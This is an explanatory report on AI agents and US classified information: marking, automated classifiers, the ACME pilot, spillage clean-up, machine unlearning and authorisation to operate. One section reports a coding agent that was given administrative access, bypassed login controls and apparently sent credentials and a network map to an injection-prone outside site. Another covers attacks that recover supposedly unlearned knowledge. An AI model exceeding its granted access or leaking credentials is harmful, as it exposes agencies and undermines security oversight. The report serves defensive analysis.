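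Derivative classification applies an earlier classification decision to a new document. The writer looks up each sensitive item in a guide or a marked source and carries the marking over. The classification applies to the information itself, so rewording a secret paragraph does not make it unclassified. A document that uses only the unclassified paragraphs of a secret report can be unclassified.

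Most of what an agent writes falls under derivative classification, since the agent works from existing documents. But when it reaches a conclusion that no source states and no classification guide covers, it has no marking to copy, and someone with original classification authority has to decide.

### Marking an agent's summary

A summary needs a mark on each portion (usually a paragraph), an overall mark and a statement of its sources. Suppose Ana's agent writes three paragraphs from the unclassified shipping register and a paragraph of the port report marked secret and SHIPS. In simplified form, the portion marks would be:

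| Paragraph in the draft | Source | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Port X has four tanker berths | Shipping register | (U) |
| Berth 4 will close on Thursday night | Port report | (S//SHIPS) |
| The closure probably means a military shipment | Both, plus the agent's inference | At least (S//SHIPS) |

The overall mark must be at least as high as the highest portion mark. Bass and colleagues express this as a lower bound instead of an equation, to allow for the compilation problem. The summary must also show who applied the markings and when the classification ends. If it draws on several classified sources, the executive order requires a list of them and the longest of their protection periods.

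Software can handle much of this, because the program running the agent knows which documents it opened and can copy their titles and dates. Portion marks are harder, because the model can cite a source for each paragraph, but other text in the context window may also have influenced the wording. A builder could have an isolated model write each paragraph from only the sources meant for it. The program could then mark the paragraph with the join of those sources' labels, without relying on the citation. Ana would still have to judge the inference about a shipment.

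### Word filters and language processing in 2001

Long before modern language models, researchers were testing software that judges the content of messages. Monteith (2001), in *Genoa TIE, Advanced Boundary Controller Experiment*, described tests of an automated guard for Project Genoa, a US defence research programme on managing international crises. The tests compared simple text filters with filters that used natural language processing. Liddy (2001), in *Information Security and Sharing*, gave figures from what appears to be the same experiment, in which Liddy's group took part.

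The simple filter blocked messages that contained words on a list. The other filter, DataShield, learned from messages that people had already sorted into releasable and unreleasable, and it used phrases, concepts and events as well as single words. Both filters processed 112 messages and their attachments.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 70% | 38% | 2.04 seconds |
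| DataShield | 96% | 99% | 9.75 seconds |
| Trained people | not given | not given | 560 seconds |

Recall is the share of unreleasable messages that the filter blocked, so the word list let 62% of them through. Precision is the share of blocked messages that were unreleasable. DataShield's 96% precision therefore means that 4% of the messages it blocked were releasable, not that it blocked only 4% of the releasable messages, as Liddy takes it to mean. If each message counts once, 99% recall is possible only if DataShield missed exactly one message and at least 67 of the 112 were unreleasable. That leaves at most 45 releasable messages, and DataShield must have blocked at least 3 of them, which is about 7% or more.

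A real guard would probably receive a much smaller share of unreleasable messages, so its precision would be lower. The experiment also doesn't show that DataShield was better than people, because Liddy gives only the reviewers' speed. Even that speed is unclear, because if 560 seconds covers the whole set, the reviewers spent five seconds on each message, which is too little for careful reading.

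### The Lincoln Laboratory study of declassified documents

In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, Gelbard and Hamilton tested whether software could assign a classification level to a whole document. They used the DISC collection of declassified American records and treated each document's original marking as the correct answer.

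Bass and colleagues built DISC from an archive's 2,459 documents on American policy towards Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, mostly from the 1960s to the 1990s. They left out duplicates and documents with unknown classifications or redacted passages. The originals are scanned pages, and turning them into text introduced errors that can remove the words that made a document secret. In one example, a spelling corrector changed a garbled "embargoed materiel" into "emerged nature" and "TOW missiles" into "OW missiles".

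Gelbard and Hamilton compared older machine-learning methods with transformer models, the family that includes today's chatbots. The best was DeBERTa, a small model that sorts text instead of writing it. It found more than 70% of the top secret documents. Its macro F1 score was 0.75, where F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* for one level,

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

and the macro score is the plain average across levels. A rare level therefore counts as much as a common one. The older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the top secret documents, which shows how little overall accuracy reveals when the most sensitive class is small.

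The researchers caution that the training set was small and that the human markings are uncertain. DISC also excludes records with redacted passages, which are probably the ones that still contain sensitive facts. A model trained on the rest may mostly learn which subjects used to be secret. Subject does help predict classification. An abstract that Schneier quotes in *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets* describes a study of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, in which negotiations and military operations were among the features that made classification more likely. But a model that relies on subject would tend to over-mark a press summary of arms talks, and it could miss one secret date in a routine report on berths.

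Agents also need classification marks for individual paragraphs, and training on whole documents does little to teach paragraph marking. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2016) uses leaked diplomatic cables, which carry a mark on each paragraph. According to Bass and colleagues, the cables from four embassies yielded 21,718 unclassified and 9,291 secret paragraphs. This is a useful amount of data, but it covers only two levels and includes no top secret material.

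Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving future models the official classification guides, perhaps through retrieval. This would be closer to what a human derivative classifier does, and an agency could update the guide without retraining the model.

### What 70% recall means for 100,000 documents

Suppose an agency runs a classifier over 100,000 documents, of which 1% are top secret, and a person spends ten minutes checking each document it flags as top secret. With 70% recall, the classifier finds 700 of the 1,000 top secret documents and marks the other 300 too low. The recall figure is rounded down from the one in the Lincoln Laboratory study, and every other figure here is illustrative.

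| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Documents to check | Share really top secret | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 1,690 | 41% | 282 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 5,650 | 12% | 942 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 10,600 | 7% | 1,767 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, one person would need almost six months to check the flagged documents, and about seven in eight would be false alarms. The 300 missed documents would remain among the 94,350 that nobody checks. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about three missed documents, so sampling can show that a classifier is missing documents but would not find most of them.

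The agency could lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags more documents. If this raised recall to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 30%, the classifier would miss only 50 top secret documents, but people would have to check 30,650 flagged documents, which would take about 5,100 hours. Checking all 100,000 by hand would take about 16,700 hours.

Agents make each miss more serious. An under-marked report passes its error to every summary an agent writes from it, because derivative classification copies markings from sources. If an agent used each of the 300 reports in ten summaries, as many as 3,000 new documents could carry markings that are too low. Label tracking would not catch this, because it computes each summary's label as the join of source labels that are already wrong.

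### Tests with larger models

Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks, but these tests do not measure how well a large model chooses between secret and top secret. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, used Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough for consumer hardware, to find sentences recording internal deliberations, which American agencies may withhold. They compared eight ways of using the model. The best asked it to reason step by step and showed it examples based on earlier errors. This beat previous classifiers on recall and F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision.

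Deciding whether a sentence contains advice to an official is different from judging the damage its disclosure could do. But both tasks depend on context that a word list cannot supply, so the result gives some reason to expect large models to outperform the older filters.

Larooij and Graus kept the model on local hardware because sending unreviewed records to an outside company is often legally or politically impossible. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) gives a similar reason for the local design of TorchSight, which sorts documents into a fixed set of security categories. The constraint is stricter on classified networks. A classifier must run on a network authorised for the highest classification a draft might need, because a top secret draft has already leaked if it reaches a checking tool on SIPRNet.

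### How suggestions affect human classifiers

The usual safeguard is to let software suggest a marking and have a person decide. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested this arrangement at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons.

In the first experiment, 14 people judged 24 short excerpts about one weapon system. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one that the researchers had made up, and a quarter with none. Correct suggestions made people better at telling classified excerpts from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse. Accuracy fell most, by 25% compared with no suggestion, when the software called a classified excerpt unclassified and explained its answer by listing terms and highlighting them in the text. The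 same wrong answer without an explanation did not cause a significant drop. People seem to have treated the explanation as evidence.

In a second experiment, seven people worked with full documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive classification guide. For classified documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy and cut the time for accurate answers by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy. People who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected it, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find mistakes.

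The samples are small, and Stites and colleagues did not run significance tests on the second experiment. They also withheld the accuracy rates for security reasons, so a doubling could mean a rise from poor to moderate accuracy. The results still fit the evidence on approval requests for agents. They also suggest that better software will not remove the problem, because a good classifier rarely makes errors and people tend to miss rare events. An agency could ask reviewers to choose a marking before they see the classifier's suggestion, at least for a sample of documents, although this would save less time.

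### The ACME pilot

In a memo on 5 October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided Air Force tools. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the memo calls for an "initial small-scale deployment" to start within six months. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the pilot for the whole department.

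Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate offices, keep systems from working together and slow innovation. The memo also says slow release of information erodes public trust. An Air Force request to industry in August had made a similar case. It said the hundreds of officials with original classification authority have old tools and high error rates, and that over-classification is frequent. It also mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reading them once would take about 4.7 million hours, so the department has a strong reason to automate at least the first pass.

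If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. This could mean a searchable record of what officials have decided, which would help people and agents find the right guide. The software could also make the decisions itself, or draft them for officials who mostly agree. The executive order gives original classification authority only to officials, so drafting decisions is legally different from making them, but there might be little difference in practice if a hurried official approves drafts without checking them carefully. The department did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use.

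Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the memo was right about over-classification and that automation could reduce human mistakes. Wallin thought that most information is not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. The worry is that software could misclassify the rest faster than people do, and that nobody would catch the mistakes before the information is shared. Allies who receive more information sooner may also protect it less well, and faster declassification could let an adversary piece together a secret from separate releases. Wallin also questioned the pilot's short timetable.

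Training data may be a problem too. The markings on past documents are the obvious examples for a classifier to learn from, but the department considers many of them too high. A model that reproduced them perfectly would score well in a test like the Lincoln Laboratory's but continue the over-classification that ACME is supposed to reduce. The pilot would need documents that experts have re-marked using current guides, preferably without seeing the old markings.

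Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that officials wanted to make the department's growing volume of classified material easier to manage. The system it describes appears to be ACME. No accuracy results were public by early December.

### Weighing over-marking against under-marking

Over-marking keeps information from people who could use it. If Ana's agent marks a port congestion notice as secret, the merchant ships it is meant for will never receive it. In Wallin's example of a coalition, a delayed review can keep information from partners who need it to coordinate. Under-marking can expose a source or a plan, and an agency cannot undo that exposure once an adversary has read the information.

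A simple calculation shows how the two costs affect the choice. Let *p* be the probability that a draft needs the higher marking, *U* the cost of under-marking it and *O* the cost of over-marking it. The higher marking is the better choice when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*O*, which is the same as

*p* > *O* ÷ (*O* + *U*).

If under-marking is 99 times as harmful as over-marking, the agency should choose the higher marking whenever *p*, the probability that the document needs it, is above 1%. For a routine supply report, where the two errors might do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for many documents.

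Software tuned for high recall would also add to over-classification and conflict with the executive order, which favors the lower level when there is significant doubt. But that rule does not let an agent ignore a source's marking, which stands until someone with authority changes it.

For agents, it is reasonable to let a model automatically raise a draft's label above the join of its sources when a guide or an unexpected combination suggests a higher level. The model could also flag paragraphs that look over-marked and cite the relevant guide entry, but a person would make any reduction. This would leave most of the over-classification problem to people for now, but it would at least direct their time to documents that somebody wants to share, such as Ana's notice, before the 140 million pages.

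## Data spillage and its clean-up when agents are involved

A draft marked too low can end up on a network not authorised for it. Security staff call this spillage. Their procedure, largely unchanged since 2006, is to find every copy and erase it or destroy the equipment that holds it. An agent makes both steps harder because it copies what it reads, often in new words, to places its user never sees.

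### Spillage, unauthorised disclosure and breach

The Department of Defense's information security manual, which the U.S. Air Force (2022) reissued with its own additions, defines a classified data spill as the transfer of classified data to an unclassified system, a system at a lower classification level, or a system not accredited for that category of information. Putting sensitive compartmented information on SIPRNet is therefore a spill even if the information is only secret.

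An unauthorised disclosure occurs when information reaches a person who lacks the clearance, authorised access or need to know. A secret file that sits unopened on an unclassified server is a spill, but perhaps not a disclosure. The manual treats it as a possible compromise until an inquiry decides. The Air Force's additions count every spill as an unauthorised disclosure, however quickly staff clean it up. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders* similarly describes spillage as one kind of leak. This stricter view suits agents, because a program may have passed on the contents of a file that no person ever opened.

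The manual uses "breach" to mean the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal information, rather than a break-in, as in everyday use. Breaches in this sense have their own notification rules.

### The official response

Two documents from the Committee on National Security Systems set the national minimum for handling classified spills. *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006) sets out what agencies must do immediately, and *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) covers the inquiry and clean-up. Both predate language-model agents, but STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage*, a defence checklist from December 2025, still cites them. A more general control, IR-9 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers spills of any protected information. Together with the defence manual, these documents give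 the following sequence.

1. **Report.** Whoever notices the spill tells the local security manager at once. The information's owner, the system's security manager and an incident response centre must also hear immediately. The text of IR-9, as reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation's *IR-9*, requires a channel that was not involved in the spill. Pasting the paragraph into an agent to ask whether it has seen it would create another copy.
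2. **Isolate.** Technical staff cut off the affected workstations, servers and backups, but preserve evidence. They treat every affected disk as classified at the level of the spilled information.
3. **Verify.** The information's owner confirms that it is classified.
4. **Find every copy.** A team works out how the information travelled, where it is now and who had access to it. IR-9 also requires a search for systems that the spill reached later.
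5. **Assess the harm.** The official who originally classified the information, or a successor, decides whether it should stay classified and what could limit the damage, such as changing a plan.
6. **Clean or destroy.** The options range from deleting a file to giving up the disk. Staff can overwrite and reuse media that held secret information. For top secret, compartmented or special access material, the manual recognises no method short of physical destruction, although an agency may keep using the disk at the higher level.
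7. **Inquire.** Someone who was not involved establishes the cause and recommends changes. Punishment is a separate decision for the commander or manager.

| Task | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report the spill | Whoever finds it | Immediately |
| Appoint an inquiry official (Air Force) | Commander or director | 3 duty days from discovery, or the next duty day after a Friday, weekend or holiday incident |
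| Complete the inquiry | Inquiry official | 10 duty days, with extensions |
| Review the classification | Original classification authority | 72 hours from notification |
| Complete a damage assessment | The same authority, with subject experts | Goal of 6 months after someone declares a compromise |
| Choose the clean-up method | Information owner and the agency where the spill occurred | None stated |

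Countermeasures can begin before the 72-hour review ends. The Committee on National Security Systems lets an agency wait to sanitise equipment in its own space until the equipment leaves its control, unless the information's owner decides otherwise. The agency still has to isolate the spill and keep unauthorised people out. This allowance helps little when the copy is on a company's server.

The clean-up method also depends on the information's classification, the storage medium, the system's security features and its users' access rights, according to Open Security Architecture, which reproduces part of NIST's explanation of IR-9. Access rights are harder to check when an agent is involved, because the agent's list of users may not include everyone who receives its output.

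### One secret paragraph in an unclassified agent

E-mail is the most common source of spills, according to the defence manual, and Breaking Defense describes answering it as a typical agent task. On Monday morning Ana, working on NIPRNet, types a secret paragraph about a berth closure, which belongs to no compartment, into an e-mail to Ben. Ben's agent reads the message, indexes it, saves a note, asks a sub-agent to check shipping times and mails a summary to three people. Ana notices the mistake on Tuesday.

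| Where the information is | Can staff find it? | Can they erase it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Yes, if the session is still open or logged | Yes, by ending the session and clearing its saved state |
| Model provider's log | Yes, with request numbers and the provider's help | Only the provider can, and a legal hold or backup may delay it |
| Cache | Often not by searching for the original words | Yes, by emptying the whole cache |
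| Vector index | Yes, if each chunk records its source | Yes, but a full rebuild may be safer |
| Memory file | Only partly, because the note may be a paraphrase | Yes, once someone identifies the note and later notes based on it |
| Summary sent to three people | Yes in the mail system, less reliably after forwarding | From managed mailboxes, but not from people's memories |
| Sub-agent | Yes, if the logs link it to the first agent | Only by repeating the search through its own log, cache and memory |

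The provider's log may hold many copies of the paragraph, because an agent's program usually sends the whole context again each time it calls the model. If the agent makes 20 calls after reading the e-mail and the provider logs each request in full, the log contains the paragraph 20 times. A search for its exact words would find those copies quickly, but only the provider can run that search on its own servers, and telling its staff which sentence to look for could reveal it to people without clearances. Giving them the request numbers instead avoids this problem.

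A court can override a deletion schedule as well. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not cover the company's enterprise service or customers with zero-retention agreements. An agency that relies on a 30-day deletion promise should find out what happens to its logs during a lawsuit.

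A provider may briefly cache a processed form of a prompt's opening to save computing, and an application may cache finished answers for reuse. A cached answer can contain the secret in different words from Ana's. Staff need not identify the affected entries before emptying the cache, because rebuilding it takes only some extra computing.

The index contains the paragraph's text and its vector, and the vector needs the same label as the text. Many vector databases mark a deleted entry so that searches skip it, and remove the data from the disk later. A test search that returns nothing therefore does not prove that the data is gone. Staff have to force the removal, or rebuild the index without the e-mail and then clean the old disk.

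The memory file is harder to search. Ana's paragraph says that berth 4 will close on Thursday night, and the agent's note says "send Thursday arrivals to berths 1–3". The note reveals the closure without using any form of the word "close", so someone who knows the subject has to read everything the agent saved after Monday morning. A second agent could help, but only on a system authorised for secret information, because searching on any other system would be another spill. For the same reason, the manual requires the human clean-up team to hold clearances at the level of the spilled information.

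Three people have still read the summary after it is deleted from their mailboxes, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) treats them differently depending on their clearance and employer. A cleared reader who had no need to know usually only needs to be told that the information is classified. A government employee without a clearance should normally be debriefed on the duty to protect it and the penalties for spreading it. If the third reader works for a shipping company with no government contract, the head of the local organisation must judge whether a debriefing would make that person more careful or just draw attention to the secret. If the summary reaches a public website, the manual bars staff from confirming its accuracy.

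By Tuesday, the nightly backups have probably copied the mail server, the index and the memory file. The manual warns that most backup systems run at night, and that staff need to know early where spilled data went. Restoring a contaminated backup a month later would bring back the paragraph everyone thought was gone.

Staff also have to avoid destroying evidence. Ending the agent's session removes one copy of the secret, but it may also remove the only record of which tools the agent called. A better order is to suspend the agent, revoke its tokens, copy its state to a system authorised for secret information, and then erase the original. If the paragraph had belonged to a compartment, every disk in the table would have to be destroyed or moved to a higher classification. This is practical for a laptop but not for a cloud server that hundreds of customers share.

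An agent can cause a spill without moving a classified paragraph to the wrong place, because its summary of unclassified reports can be classified under the compilation rule. No guard or mail filter detects anything classified arriving, and the source reports may have several owners. The manual tells security managers to consider classified compilations when they review new IT systems, which is a better time to address the problem than after the summary has gone out.

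### Removing information from a trained model

If the provider trains a model on its logs, or Ben's office fine-tunes one on its mail, the paragraph can influence the model's weights. Staff cannot then locate the paragraph in the weights and delete it. A model may be unable to reproduce a paragraph that appeared only once in its training data. However, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models memorise more when training text contains duplicates. Twenty copies in a log would increase the risk of reproduction unless the provider removed duplicates before training.

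The most reliable remedy is to delete the paragraph and everything derived from it from the training data, then retrain from a copy of the weights saved before the spill. This may take hours for a small fine-tuned model but could take months for a large general-purpose one. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a way to shorten retraining by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 equal parts, removing one spilled document requires retraining on only about a twentieth of the data. However, each model learns from less material, so the combined system may be less accurate.

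Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. A common method continues training with the aim of minimising

*L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget),

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts a set of text and λ sets the strength of forgetting. Training makes the model worse at predicting the spilled text while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. A low score on questions about the berth does not prove that the information has gone, because the model may have learned only to avoid the answer.

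*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asking about others that could not be inferred from them. The fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that an attacker may not need to train the model. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can round away the small changes made by unlearning. Models that had also been trained to preserve their general usefulness retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

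Lee and colleagues describe a more thorough method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They added noise to an unlearned model's weights, then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one's outputs. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data and took 60–80% as much compute to produce. They tested this on simple language and arithmetic tasks, so the result is weak evidence that the method could remove one paragraph from a large model.

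None of this meets the standard that agencies apply to disks, which they can overwrite using an approved procedure. An agency can more safely relabel its own model's weights as secret and move them to SIPRNet, as the Committee on National Security Systems allows for contaminated media. A company cannot do that with a public model. If the company cannot retrain the model, the agency has to assume that someone may extract the information and plan accordingly, perhaps by closing a different berth.

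### The reported Accenture case

The best-known reported incident involves sensitive unclassified information. On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott of WIRED reported that a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Constantin (2026), in *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months*, says WIRED's report relies on unnamed sources.

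Several intelligence agencies used the system, which ran on NIPRNet and held CUI. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes it as a production environment, meaning that it was in use. The contractor reportedly wanted the agent to write code and start cloud servers, and gave it a personal login, the design fault that separate agent identities are meant to prevent. The login gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass controls in the normal login process. The agent also saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf.

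The agent needed internet access for this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), WIRED wrote that the agent "appears" to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website, whose name WIRED withheld. NIST had reportedly identified the site as high risk because a flaw could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it and fixed the vulnerability.

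Nobody has publicly established that an attacker used the information. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a source told WIRED it was unclear what happened to the data after it left, or whether the outside service still had it. There was no evidence that hackers had entered classified systems.

Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, described two ways the harm could still reach classified information. First, the location of dangerous materials and the weak points of their storage site might each be CUI but together reveal something classified, a problem known as compilation. Second, someone with the leaked credentials could plant a backdoor in code while developers are testing it on NIPRNet, before they install it on classified networks. The usual automated checks might miss the backdoor because they look for accidental flaws. 凤凰网 reports both only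 as possibilities.

The reporting dispute concerns a different rule from the 72-hour classification review. WIRED said that defence staff and federal contractors must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of discovering it. WIRED's sources said that Accenture's staff did not at first treat the matter as serious or urgent, and that the company did not initially tell the government. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, said such an incident would need to be reported, but that contractors risk losing work when they disclose one.

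Accenture denies the allegations. A spokesperson said that a thorough and independent investigation had found them "to be without merit" and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture did not say who investigated. Bot Mutiny reports that, when pressed by WIRED, the company did not dispute that something had happened that could be called an incident. The Department of Defense would not comment on its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation. Defence staff were barred from using Claude at the time of the report.

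If this description is accurate, deleting files would be a small part of the clean-up. The system's owner would also need to change the leaked passwords, cancel open sessions, and look for new accounts created with administrative access. Even after these steps, a leaked network map would stay useful to an attacker until the network changed. Someone would also have to review two months of code. Because the Anthropic account was personal, the department probably had no contract under which it could demand that Anthropic hand over or delete its logs.

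### Uploads to ChatGPT and an assistant that ignored labels

A spill can also happen when someone has permission to use a commercial tool. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automatic security warnings. Gottumukkala had obtained an exception to use ChatGPT when most Department of Homeland Security staff could not. CISA said the use was short-term and limited, with departmental controls in place.

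The warnings show that monitoring detected the uploads. But detection after an upload cannot retrieve the text, and permission to use a service does not determine which documents may be uploaded to it. A control that checks each document's marking before upload would address both problems, provided the marking is correct.

Microsoft documented a failure of that kind of control in early 2026. A coding error had let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise e-mails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels and a policy meant to exclude them, according to a service notice reported by BleepingComputer. Microsoft detected the problem in January and began deploying a fix in February. It said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

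That makes the error much less serious than exposing one employee's mail to another. But the labels were supposed to limit what the assistant processed, not just what a person could open. On a network where an agent also sends summaries, a similar error would give it labelled text that it could then send to new readers. The error was in ordinary code around the model, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented it.

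Investigators may also lack a record of what an assistant read. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log could omit that Copilot had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that month. Investigators of a spill who relied on the affected logs could have concluded that nobody had opened a file that Copilot had summarised.

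### Preventing and shortening a spill

The most useful precautions reduce the number of copies and keep them where the agency can reach them. Private model hosting, where the model runs on servers the agency controls, gives the agency's security staff access to the log and cache that a provider would otherwise hold. It also makes it easier for the agency to use the rule that lets it delay sanitising equipment in its own space. Even with private hosting, a NIPRNet server is still not authorised to hold Ana's paragraph.

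Keeping documents out of training avoids the hardest part of the clean-up, which is removing them from a trained model. Fortune (2026) describes retrieval systems that hold sensitive information in a secure library, separate from what the commercial model has learned. Deleting a document from such a library and rebuilding the index takes far less time than retraining a model. Administrators must still clean the context windows, logs and notes that contain material from it.

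Egress limits restrict where an agent can send data. In the reported Accenture case, a rule allowing connections only to approved sites might have stopped the credentials from leaving. The rule would have failed if somebody had approved the risky site because the coding agent needed it as a tool. The program should therefore also keep credentials out of the context window and block outgoing requests that contain them. A scan for classification markings is easy to add, but it would have missed Ana's paragraph because she typed it without a marking.

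Deleting all logs after 30 days limits what an attacker can steal, but if an inquiry begins on day 60, the first month of evidence is gone. As a compromise, an agency can delete full text quickly and keep a smaller provenance log for longer. For each model call, this log would record the documents in the context, their labels, the outputs and the recipients, using ID numbers in place of content. It would have to omit titles and filenames because they can be secret too.

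With such a log, Tuesday's search begins with the number of Ana's e-mail. The program lists every call that had the e-mail in its context, every output from those calls, and every later call that received one of those outputs. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. The list will include some harmless documents, because a model can read a paragraph without using it, but it will also include the note about berths 1–3, which a word search would miss. Staff can suspend everything on the list within minutes, and a cleared person can then decide what to erase. The log won't show whether a recipient read the summary aloud or retyped it elsewhere, so security staff still have to interview the three readers.

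## Authorising agents to operate on classified networks

Before an office can run an agent on SIPRNet, a senior official has to decide that its safeguards are good enough and formally accept the remaining risk. This decision is called an authorisation to operate (ATO). The ATO process suits systems that change little between reviews, but an agent can change whenever its supplier updates the model or its owner adds a tool.

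### Six steps to an authorisation

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) governs the authorisation of defence systems. Its six main steps would apply as follows to an agent that searches port reports on SIPRNet.

1. The owner categorises the system by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The port agent might rate high for confidentiality but low for availability, because analysts can still search by hand.
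2. The owner chooses security controls, such as access limits and audit logs. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, describes the controls, and an instruction called CNSSI 1253 applies them to national security systems.
3. The owner puts the controls in place and documents them.
4. A security control assessor tests whether they work.
5. The authorising official weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system. The official can approve it, approve it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse.
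6. The owner monitors the system and reports changes that affect the risk.

The current version of NIST's Risk Management Framework adds a preparatory step to the original six. In an earlier version of the framework, the Department of Defense (2014) required every system to have its own authorising official. Under that rule, one named person is responsible for an agent even though its model, data and tools may come from three different organisations.

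Systems that hold sensitive compartmented information follow a separate authorisation route under the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 503. They also have their own overlay, a set of adjustments that fit the standard controls to one kind of system. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, from the defence information centre CSIAC, dates the overlay's approval to November 2023.

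An office that wanted the same agent on SIPRNet and JWICS would probably need separate approvals from two officials. Under reciprocity, the second official could reuse the first one's test results. *Outpaced*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that reciprocity has been less useful than intended and that duplicated approvals still make it hard to spread software across the services. One likely reason is that an official who accepts someone else's tests is still responsible for the risk.

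### The 2025 construct and continuous authorisation

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a successor to this process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It criticised the older framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Once a system is in use, automated monitoring tracks threats in real time through dashboards and alerts. The aim is to maintain a "constant ATO posture" instead of assessing systems only occasionally.

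The announcement contained little detail. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported in *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* that the release consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, asked whether the change was only cosmetic and pointed out that a system can have an ATO without being secure.

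The construct had changed what the department wanted from the process, but owners still had to follow the older framework well into 2026. In December 2025, a memo from the U.S. Army (2025) still listed the framework's instruction among its references. Aaron Bishop, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, told an audience in 2026, "I hate it the way it is today", and promised reform over the coming months, according to GovConWire. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also described the overhaul as still in progress. CSIAC's changelog lists no replacement for the instruction up to 3 August 2026.

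Continuous authorisation is older than the construct. Traditional approvals usually last about three years. Under continuous authorisation, an organisation that can show constant monitoring, active defence and secure software development may release changes without seeking a new approval each time. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) set its criteria for adopting this approach. The DoD CIO publishes its guidance on continuous authorisation alongside documents on DevSecOps, a way of building software in which automatic checks run on every change.

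This approach suits agents in one respect, because they change far more often than every three years. But its value depends on what the monitoring measures. A dashboard that counts missing security patches would show nothing wrong if a new model started putting secret berth dates into unclassified notices. CSET also found that the reforms change little in the first half of the approval process, where new commercial suppliers lose the most time.

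### The extra approval for a cross-domain link

An ATO for the agent does not permit it to send anything to another network. The Department of Defense's cross-domain policy requires a second decision because a link creates risk for every system connected to it, and one system's authorising official cannot accept that risk for everybody. Combining the policy with Adam's 2024 briefing gives this sequence:

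1. The organisation confirms that it has an operational need for the link and contacts its cross-domain support office, which works with the national office at the NSA.
2. It chooses a product from the national baseline list if it can. Otherwise it modifies a listed product or, as a last resort, waits at least two to five years for a new one.
3. A certified laboratory tests any new or modified product.
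4. Officials assess the expected risk. Engineers then install the product and test it at the site, and officials assess the risk again as it actually stands.
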